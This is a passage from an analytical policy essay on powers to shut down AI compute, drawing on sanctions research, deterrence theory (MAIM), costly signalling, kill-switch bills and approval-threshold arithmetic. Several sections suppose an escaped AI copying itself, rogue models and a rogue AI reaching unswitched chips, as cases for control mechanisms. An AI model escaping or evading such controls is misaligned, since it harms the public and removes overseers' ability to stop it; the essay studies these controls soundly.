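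Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, accepted only 5 of the 40 successes, or about 4 percent of all 115 cases. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demands, the concession came after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and nothing else explained it better. By his count, force or the threat of force settled 18 of the other 35 cases. In 8 there was no evidence that the target had made the demanded concessions, 6 were ordinary trade disputes, and 3 were unclear. One of the 18 was the Suez crisis of 1956, in which Britain and France faced a Soviet nuclear threat as well as American economic pressure.

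Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, replied that the study had asked whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, not whether they caused it. Pape defended his findings in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998). The political scientist David Baldwin considered whether scholars in this debate "are talking about different things". Pape's question is more useful to anyone considering a threat, because it is about what the threat would achieve by itself. But his standard is strict, since it gives sanctions no credit where they helped military force succeed.

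The two sides also disagree about facts. Hufbauer writes that the threat of sanctions alone dissuaded Taiwan from pursuing nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Pape counts Taiwan as a failure because it went on reprocessing nuclear fuel after promising not to. A developer could likewise promise to stop a training run and then restart it at another site, so a threat to halt or seize compute achieves little without a way to check compliance.

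Data on imposed sanctions alone may make threats look less effective than they are. Targets willing to give in may do so when threatened, which would leave mostly stubborn targets to be sanctioned. Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, therefore used data on 888 cases from 1971 to 2000 that included threats nobody carried out. They tested every combination of 18 possible explanations, using 262,143 statistical models. Severe costs to the target and the involvement of international institutions were associated with success at every stage. The severity of costs corresponds roughly to *D* in the model above.

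*When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019), a review for the Washington think tank CNAS, reports an academic consensus that sanctions produce some meaningful change in about 40 percent of cases. Hufbauer's figures show large differences within that average.

| Kind of case | Success rate in Hufbauer's data |
|---|---|
| Target was previously friendly | 46% |
| Target was previously hostile | 18% |
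| Target was a democracy | 47% |
| Target was an autocracy | 27% |
| Modest policy change, since 1970 | 46% (16 of 35) |
| Major or military goals, since 1970 | 28% (15 of 53; the essay itself prints 22%) |

An American threat meant to make China stop its leading AI projects would fall into the worst category on every count. Most of the few partial successes against hostile targets also involved force or the threat of it. Threatening a friendly country to make it tighten its controls on chip smuggling would be much more likely to work.

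Sanctions are a loose comparison for a compute cutoff in several ways. In 34 of the 40 cases that Pape reexamined, the target lost 5 percent of its national product or less, and successful sanctions took more than four years on average. A compute cutoff could stop most of one industry's work within days, which favors the coercer. Most sanctions cases also involve states, which can draw on taxes and patriotic feeling to hold out. Pape thinks sanctions fail mainly because of nationalism and substitution. A company can rely less on either, and its investors may want it to settle.

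Many chip controls are meant to slow a rival rather than coerce it. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said their purpose was to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Pape calls this kind of restriction a *strategic embargo* and leaves it out of his count, because the target can't end it by complying. The better test of such an embargo is how far it delays the rival.

### When a switch frightens people who have done nothing

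The power to shut down AI compute can frighten others even if its holder never threatens to use it. Robert Jervis, in his 1978 article "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma", asked when a state can make itself safer without alarming its neighbors. He thought this depended mainly on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether others can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. The table applies the four combinations of these factors to shutdown powers.

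| | Others can tell that it is defensive | Others can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| **Defense has the advantage** | Safest: a state puts off-switches only in its own data centers | Some fear, but manageable: exported chips need licenses, and the buyers own plenty of other chips |
| **Offense has the advantage** | Peaceful states can show it by avoiding offensive tools: a state gives up weapons for attacking foreign data centers | Most dangerous: exported chips need licenses that expire within hours, and the buyers depend on those chips |

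Offense has the advantage if the side that acts first can disable most of its rival's compute before the rival can respond, and the rival needs months to recover. Chip licenses that last only hours would give offense this advantage against a country with few other chips. Containment needs licenses that short, so making containment faster also makes the security dilemma worse.

A switch that works only on its owner's territory is easier to recognize as defensive than a license on exported chips. So is a fixed limit on training that applies to every chip, including those of whoever imposes it.

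Jervis was writing about armies and missiles, and applying his argument to compute overstates the danger in one respect. A nuclear-armed state that lost all its AI chips would still have its nuclear weapons, so moving first wouldn't be decisive unless AI had already become powerful enough to threaten those weapons.

### How a rival prepares

A rival can reduce the damage by stockpiling chips. In November 2023 Tencent's Martin Lau told investors that the company had one of China's largest inventories of AI chips, enough for at least a couple more generations of its model. Unlike oil, chips aren't used up when they are used, but a stockpile falls behind as competitors add compute. If the world's stock of AI compute doubles every seven months and a competitor keeps pace, a stockpile that equals the competitor's compute today will equal about 9 percent of it in two years.

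A developer can make a cutoff less likely to work by spreading its compute over many providers and countries. This is easier to do with inference than with a large training run.

Substitution takes longer but does the most lasting damage to the holder's power. Europe's attempts to build its own cloud services are one example, and Fishman describes another in finance. After Washington cut Russian firms off from parts of its financial system in 2014, China set up its own payment network, which now has about 1,700 participating institutions in more than 120 countries. China only needs to be able to expand the network quickly in a crisis, not to replace the dollar with it. A country could do the same with a small domestic chip industry, accepting poor chips in peacetime to keep the factories and engineers it would need after a cutoff.

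Fishman concludes that a government trying to coerce a target shouldn't tighten restrictions gradually, because the target adapts after each step. Hufbauer gives similar advice. But the holder shouldn't always use the full cutoff at once, because a cutoff already in force can't deter anything.

A counter-threat instead raises the losses the holder would suffer from carrying out a shutdown. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets and many electronic products. It earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. By contrast, researchers at the US Geological Survey estimated that losing 30 percent of the American supply of just one of them, neodymium, would reduce US output by 2.2 percent, or more than $600 billion. Washington would have to expect a loss like this if it switched off China's compute, so China has good reason to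 doubt that Washington would do it. Farrell writes in *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, that America has to adjust to a world in which it isn't the only power with chokepoints.

A rival's most dangerous response is to attack before the switch covers enough chips to matter. Suppose states A and B are dividing something worth 100. If B attacks now, it expects to keep 50 but lose 20 in the fighting, which leaves 30. Once A's switch covers most of B's compute, B expects A to leave it only 10. A could promise B 40, and both would be better off than in a war. But once the switch is in place, A will have no reason to keep its promise, and B knows this. B may therefore attack even though both sides understand the situation perfectly and neither wants to fight. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*.

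### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists think this willingness to attack could keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a system of deterrence called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, then head of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They argue that no major power would let a rival build superintelligence unopposed, because the rival's success would threaten its survival whether the rival controlled the superintelligence or lost control of it.

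The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would first spy on the project and might then secretly tamper with a training run. Open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that serve them would come next, followed by physical attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect its data centers by burying or fortifying them, because the work would take years and rivals could act first. To make the system more stable, they want states to agree on the steps of escalation, build data centers far from cities, and let others inspect projects so that nobody mistakes ordinary AI work for a bid for dominance. They also mention joint off-switches.

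This power differs from the one in the "burn all GPUs" story because no single group would hold it and it would be aimed at particular projects instead of all GPUs. But a state would have to use it before its rival had attacked anyone, whereas nuclear deterrence works by threatening to retaliate for an attack.

Sabotage may have to be very reliable to deter a state from racing. Suppose a state gains 100 if it races and wins, loses 20 if its rivals stop it, and gets nothing if it holds back. If *x* is the chance that the rivals detect the race and stop it in time, the expected value of racing is 100 − 120*x*. Racing is the better choice unless *x* is above 83 percent. Rivals that detect nine races out of ten, and stop nine out of ten of those, stop only 81 percent of races. If the prize is 1,000, as it might be for lasting dominance, *x* has to exceed 98 percent.

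In the example above, mutual restraint is a *Nash equilibrium* when detection and sabotage are reliable enough, meaning that no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. The forum post *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* therefore overstates its case in arguing that MAIM never settles into such an equilibrium. But its worry about miscalculation is reasonable, because a state that overestimates its chance of hiding a project will start one.

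According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, rivals would need to be able to observe and interrupt AI progress at some level, and interrupting it there would have to prevent the development of AI smarter than humans. Both conditions become harder to meet as algorithms improve and a dangerous project needs fewer chips. Another critic, Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence more broadly.

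*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favorable to deterrence, calling it a promising strategy and noting that it would slow both sides down, whereas a race speeds both up. But the paper considers it implausible that sabotage could halt AI permanently, and it warns of military escalation. If developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would be "dangerously unstable". This is the trade-off between *p* and *D* again. Secret sabotage is easy to carry out but may delay the target by only a few months. A missile strike would do much more damage, but the target may not believe that anyone would order one, because it could start a war.

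Hendrycks and Khoja reply to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway once they saw a rival's project as a threat to their survival, so the choice would be between sabotage with agreed limits and sabotage without them. This is a good answer if states are that frightened, but if they aren't, announcing the doctrine could lead them to plan attacks they had not considered.

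### Whether the leader can promise restraint

The leading state could also solve the commitment problem by making its promise believable. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask whether the United States could show that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, which they call "trampling". They don't assume that AI will make trampling possible, only that a rival may fear it will and consider attacking first. They note that researchers disagree widely about how likely such an attack is, with Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end.

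An aggressive country can also claim to be peaceful, so the United States would have to do something that such a country would not do. Patell and Guest discuss four kinds of these *costly signals*. Some of their examples involve states showing that they are willing to fight.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public pledge | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
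| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilizing troops | An aggressor would pay too, to avoid being attacked |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | An aggressor would pay this as well |
| Reducible costs | Now, with some of it returned if it keeps its promise | Assets held in escrow | The deposit must be worth more than the gains from dominance |

All four face two difficulties. A loss that seems large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. Intentions can also change, since new leaders take office and existing ones may grow more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

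A more ambitious approach is to make it impossible for the United States to trample other countries, even under a future government that wanted to. Patell and Guest call this a *foreclosure guarantee* and connect it with Schelling's observation that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The United States could build AI systems that lacked the dangerous abilities, or that refused to use them against other countries. But developers can't yet make a model refuse reliably, and a model that looks harmless might help invent a weapon or build a successor with fewer restrictions. Rivals would also need to know that no secret model existed, which might require inspectors to track much of the computing power in the United States.

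Patell and Guest conclude that the promise would be very hard to believe if a rival were sure that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power. A less certain rival needs less reassurance. Suppose it sees a 50 percent chance that such power is possible, a 40 percent chance that the United States will get it first, and a 50 percent chance that Washington would then trample its enemies. Together, these make a 10 percent risk. If diplomacy and costly signals cut the last figure to 20 percent, the risk falls to 4 percent, which is low enough to prevent an attack by a rival that would attack only at 5 percent or more. The promise also doesn't have to last forever if the rival expects to catch up.

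A country that controls switches in exported chips could apply some of these ideas by letting a rival buy a set number of chips without switches, enough to keep hospitals, banks and some research going after a cutoff. The rival could test whether such a chip kept working for months without a license, and refuse later firmware updates. That would be easier than checking that no secret AI model exists anywhere in the United States. But these chips would also keep running if a rogue AI reached them.

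## Limits on who may use a shutdown power

Exempting some chips from a shutdown switch would prevent its holder from shutting down all of a rival's compute. Most other proposed limits would still allow a full shutdown but restrict when the holder may act, for how long, or with whose consent. Each limit prevents some abuse, but nearly all would make a real emergency harder to handle.

| Limit | Abuse it prevents | What it costs in an emergency |
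|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | Shutting down a company on a vague pretext | A dangerous system may not fit the definition |
| Independent proof | Acting on a competitor's unsupported claim | Hours or days of checking |
| Court approval | Punishing a company in the name of safety | Time to prepare and argue the case |
| Graduated measures | Stopping a whole company over one bad account | The system can spread while officials try mild steps |
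| Automatic expiry | Keeping up the pressure indefinitely | The order may lapse before the danger does |
| Preserved weights | Destroying a rival's model for good | Somebody may steal the surviving copy |
| Compensation | Inflicting losses for free | Officials may hesitate over the bill |
| Equal rules for the holder | Stopping rivals while carrying on oneself | The holder may have to halt AI it needs for defense |
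| Control shared among states | One state's use of the switch against the others | The states may disagree or answer too late |

### Triggers, proof and judges

Feldgoise and colleagues point out that kill switches are standard in refineries and chemical plants, where they halt a process when conditions become hazardous. Operators can read the pressure in a tank from a gauge, so they don't have to argue about whether it is too high. Because there is no such gauge for loss of control over an AI system, a law has to describe the danger in words, which gives some discretion to whoever applies it.

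The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* argues that governors should need objective, verifiable findings before they invoke emergency powers over AI. Legislators wrote many state emergency laws with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, but the laws often cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. Once a governor declares an emergency, many of these laws let the governor suspend regulations and commandeer private property. A governor may therefore already have an untested way to seize a data center, whether or not the kill switch bills pass.

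A trigger based on measured harm is hard to fake but comes late. Suppose an escaped system has done $1 million of damage and the total doubles every day. The total passes $100 million, the House bill's figure for economic damage, after about a week, and $1 billion after ten days. A trigger based on predicted harm would let officials act on the first day, but predictions are easier to exaggerate than losses.

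The Cato article also says that a laboratory's internal warning shouldn't be enough without independent scrutiny. In June, an outside evaluator could have tested both the warning attributed to Amazon and Anthropic's reply to it. If an AI escaped, though, much of the evidence may be on machines that no evaluator can reach. In that case, officials could order an immediate, short halt that would lapse unless an evaluator confirmed the danger within a few days.

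American surveillance law already treats judges in a similar way. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorize surveillance without a court order but must apply to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court within seven days. That court usually hears only the government's side, in secret. From 1979 to 2012 it rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications. Officials may have withdrawn or rewritten weak applications, so the figure doesn't prove that the judges were careless. Still, a company could hardly count on such a hearing to protect it if it wasn't there to argue its side.

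Anthropic sued after the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, and the two sides first argued the case in an open hearing on March 24 (Batt 2026, *The Problem with AI in War is Much Bigger Than Anthropic's Fight*). TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* reports that a federal judge found the government's action was likely unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. So a judge can recognize a punitive order even when officials defend it on national security grounds. But such review takes weeks, and in an emergency it could come only after the shutdown.

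### Limiting the damage from a wrong order

Starting with mild measures protects a company's other customers, but it can be disastrous against a system that copies itself. If the number of copies doubles every hour and officials try three mild steps for two hours each, they end up facing 64 times as many copies. A law on graduated measures therefore has to let officials skip steps, which a dishonest official could exploit by falsely claiming that copying had begun.

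During the pandemic, two states curbed their governors' power to prolong emergencies. According to Cato, Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them. A 21-day cap would not have helped Anthropic, whose models were back after 18 days, so an AI order would need a much shorter limit. Someone other than the issuing official would also have to decide on extensions, or that official could keep renewing the order.

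*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) examines what US law should do if some future AI systems had the rights of persons. It concludes that the law would permit reversible suspension, which stores a system's weights and state, in almost every scenario that matters for safety, but that permanent deletion might be a problem. The distinction also matters to companies, because they can restart a suspended model but may need months to retrain a deleted one.

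Stored weights can be stolen, but ordering their deletion might not remove that risk. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Developers train a model on many chips and save numerous checkpoints, so copies are spread across many places before anyone decides that the model is dangerous. Even a developer that had deleted every copy couldn't prove it to a rival state.

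Compensation would make a careless order expensive. A firm with $30 billion in annual revenue would lose about $1.5 billion over 18 days. But officials would be spending taxpayers' money, and a government that wanted to hold back a foreign competitor might consider the price low. Compensation also would not restore the competitor's lead.

Compensating operators for their losses might speed up a justified shutdown, because they would have less reason to stall. The government should probably not compensate a developer whose negligence let the system escape, since the public would then be paying for that negligence.

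A company that reports a competitor's model could also be required to deposit security. A company that asks a court to seize a stolen trade secret must already do this, in case the seizure turns out to be wrongful. The requirement would discourage malicious reports, along with some honest ones.

A shutdown rule that applies equally to the holder's own compute can still favor the stronger side. Suppose state A has 60 units of compute and state B has 40, and a rule makes both switch off half. A's share of the working compute stays at 60 percent. But if a leading training run needs at least 25 units, A can still do one with its remaining 30, while B, with only 20, no longer can.

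B would also need to know that A had stopped. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, states could disconnect their chips and let a rival's inspectors check that the chips have no power. He doubts that governments would readily admit those inspectors to military data centers, where some of the chips may be. If a rogue AI were loose, A might also want to keep some of its systems running to hunt for it. If A were exempted for that purpose, B would find it hard to tell whether A was cheating.

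### Five keyholders

A *keyholder* is a person or body asked to approve a shutdown before it takes effect. Suppose five keyholders decide independently, and each approves a justified shutdown with probability 0.9 and an abusive one with probability 0.2. If the rule requires *k* approvals, the chance that a shutdown goes ahead is the sum, from *j* = *k* to 5, of C(5, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)⁵⁻ʲ. Here *p* is the probability that each keyholder approves, and C(5, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* keyholders out of five.

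An abusive shutdown that needs three approvals has a 5.8 percent chance of getting them, which is the sum of the chances of exactly three approvals (5.12 percent), four (0.64 percent) and five (0.03 percent).

| Approvals needed | A justified shutdown goes ahead | An abusive one goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 67% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 26% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 59% | 0.03% |

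Three approvals look like a good compromise, but the best number depends on how the risk of abuse compares with the risk of missed emergencies. Requiring four instead of three blocks another 5.1 percent of abusive shutdowns and another 7.3 percent of justified ones. That is worthwhile only if the expected harm from abusive requests, based on how often they arise and how much damage they could do, is at least 1.4 times that from real emergencies. Someone who thinks a missed emergency could kill everyone would want fewer approvals. Two are better than three if the expected harm from emergencies is more than about 25 times that from abusive requests.

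Collecting more approvals also takes longer. Suppose all five keyholders will approve, and their response times are exponentially distributed with an average of one hour. On average, the first approval arrives after 12 minutes, the third after 47 minutes and the fifth after two hours and 17 minutes. An attack could also cut off some of the keyholders. If two were unreachable, the other three would all have to approve, and a justified shutdown would go ahead only 73 percent of the time.

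A two-stage rule would help. Any one keyholder could order a halt of a few hours, but extending it would require three to agree. A justified halt would then almost certainly start quickly. An abusive halt would start 67 percent of the time but last beyond the first few hours only 5.8 percent of the time. The rule would also have to prevent hostile keyholders from taking turns ordering short halts.

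All of these figures depend on the keyholders deciding independently. If all five answer to one government and yield to it together, 20 percent of abusive attempts get all five approvals and the rest get none. An abusive attempt therefore has a 20 percent chance of success whether the rule requires one approval or five.

The AI Kill Switch Act makes the Secretary of Homeland Security consult two other senior officials. Requiring their consent would protect a company from a rogue Secretary but much less from a determined president, who can dismiss all three. Requiring the consent of companies instead wouldn't solve this if the companies were all American. A Lawfare article on Europe's dependence on American technology notes that the US government, rather than any provider, holds the legal power to cut off foreign users, and that only the government can agree to limit it.

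In a mixed group, the number of approvals required should exceed the number of keyholders that any one government can sway. If three of the five keyholders answer to one government and always vote together, a rule of three leaves the chance of abuse at 20 percent. A rule of four cuts it to 7.2 percent, because at least one outsider must also agree, and a rule of five cuts it to 0.8 percent.

### Dividing the keys among states

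Independence is easier to find among states that distrust each other. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how two hostile blocs might share control of AI chips. Each bloc would design and make its own guarantee processor, the part that checks what a chip is doing, and every chip would carry one of each. If the two processors' outputs didn't match, the chip would lock down. The blocs could also put one tamper-proof enclosure inside another, so that neither had to trust the other's work. Aarne and Petrie hope the duplication would raise the added cost of security only from something like 5 percent to 10 percent.

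This arrangement protects against a bloc that wants to break the rules, because its own processor can't approve forbidden work alone. It protects less well against a bloc that wants to stop the other's chips, because if either processor can cause a mismatch, a hidden flaw in one is enough to shut the chip down. Aarne and Petrie see a related danger in letting one bloc make the only guarantee processor for the other's chips, since the bloc that makes it could misuse the license mechanism.

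The same problem arises in any scheme that requires several parties' permission to run something. Slashdot described one such scheme in 2024, in which several parties would have to approve risky training. If all five keyholders must renew a chip's license, one refusal stops the chip, so the abuse rate is the 67 percent in the first row of the table. If any three of the five signatures are enough to renew it, stopping the chip takes three refusals, and the rate falls to 5.8 percent.

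Sharing control within a group does not protect states outside it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would certify each country's rules, and an agreement to deny advanced chips to countries without certification. He also proposes that the United States and its allies do the largest training runs together. The members of that project would have a commercial and military interest in how strictly the agency treated everyone else. The agency could still be fairer than the United States acting alone if countries that were denied certification could appeal to someone with no share in the project.

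Close allies have reason to want such protection. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* notes that the June order cut Britain off from Anthropic's two models without warning, and that the British government has similar export powers. Yet the government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September, Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The headline's objection has some force, since a purely British switch wouldn't stop a system running in the United States.

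### Who wants to decide

Lieu and Moran want the federal government to have what Lieu calls "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). Kennedy's bill leaves the decision to the developer. He considers the bill imperfect but necessary (The New York Sun, *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy's Bill To Mandate AI 'Kill Switches'*). Newsom turned to state law because of what he called the federal government's "abject failure" to create meaningful oversight (The Indian Express, *What is a kill switch*, 2026).

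These answers conflict. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in the Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Each bill names someone to give the order, so that question is unclear mainly because the bills name different people. The uncertainty about when a shutdown would be justified seems the most serious, because the House bill's "high-stakes context" and California's "serious risk" leave that judgment to whoever holds the power.

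Anthropic's draft would give that judgment to a federal court. The company favors a court because this year it lost two models to an official's letter but did well before a judge. It also has an interest in delay, since a developer ordered to stop its best-selling model gains from every day of argument, whether or not the order is right.

Some critics oppose any mandated switch. Adam Thierer of R Street told Reason in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion, and that the power was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways". He also fears that companies would meet the government's standard and stop competing on safety. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its title. Gary Barlet of the security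 company Illumio made a milder one, telling ITPro in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that a switch could disrupt businesses overnight if officials used it too aggressively or without clear standards.

The Trump administration also opposes new mandates. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, which could lead to a conflict with California over a kill switch. Lieu's office replied the next day that only Congress could override state laws with a national framework, according to Broadband Breakfast. But the administration does not oppose all shutdowns, since its Commerce Department ordered the one in June.

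That order is also a problem for the other critics, because defeating the bills would leave officials with the power they used against Anthropic and no new limits on it. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes Rozenshtein's similar argument that the government has enormous power over leading models but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. Someone who fears abuse more than rogue AI should therefore want a law that restricts the existing powers, even if it creates no new ones.

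### The risk of having no power to stop AI

Barnett mainly worries that governments will decide to restrain AI and find that they no longer can. His plan for restraint resembles MIRI's proposed treaty, which would cap training and monitor data centers.

The plan depends on catching dangerous models before anyone trains them. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Once such a model existed, governments would have to monitor even small clusters. If someone published its weights, which for the top open models take up about a terabyte, controlling it might be impossible.

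Better algorithms will also make a fixed limit on training compute less effective over time. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A run that takes 100,000 GPUs today would need about 11,000 in two years at the slow rate and about 28 at the fast one. Housing 11,000 GPUs would still take a conspicuous data center, but 28 would fit in a small room.

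He rates this kind of progress as almost impossible to reverse, and the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse. He recommends acting early because nobody knows where the points of no return are. The case is persuasive if one thinks a halt might someday be necessary, since by the time there is proof, the chips could be in too many places and the algorithms too good for a halt to work.

His recommendations would nevertheless give whoever controls the chips more power over everyone else. He wants new chips to have always-on location checks that they must pass "in order to function". Whoever runs those checks could disable a chip by rejecting its location data. He also wants governments to limit direct sales to small buyers and steer them toward renting from large cloud providers. A hospital or university that might have owned its chips would then depend on an account that someone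 else could suspend. Finally, he advises keeping chipmaking concentrated and letting chipmaking equipment go only to countries likely to accept verification, which would leave other countries with no alternative source of chips.

The last two measures matter most for coercion because they take away substitutes. In the earlier example, a target that stood to lose 100 but could recover 60 would refuse to concede 30. If concentration reduced what it could recover to 20, its expected loss from refusing would rise from 20 to 40, and it would give in even though the holder was no more willing to carry out its threat.

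Barnett expects his measures to have relatively small drawbacks today. For a country that imports its chips, lost bargaining power could be one of the larger ones. It would give that country a reason to build its own supply chain or buy from smugglers, and either would undermine the tracking. Promises of supply could reduce this danger, particularly if several states with chip or equipment makers gave them jointly, so that no state could cut off the chips alone.

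Some of his advice does not have this effect. Protecting whistleblowers, reporting dangerous capabilities and finding ways to tell training from inference would help governments decide when to act but would not let them switch off a foreign data center. If rivals tell each other where their large data centers are, each side gets a similar view of the other, but each also learns where to attack.

Location checks could also be less coercive if a chip that failed to report prompted an inspection instead of shutting down. Inspectors would be far too slow against an escaped AI, but Barnett's plan mainly concerns training, and a large run usually takes weeks or months. The inspectors would still need a right of entry within days, because a government that expelled them could quickly finish a forbidden run.
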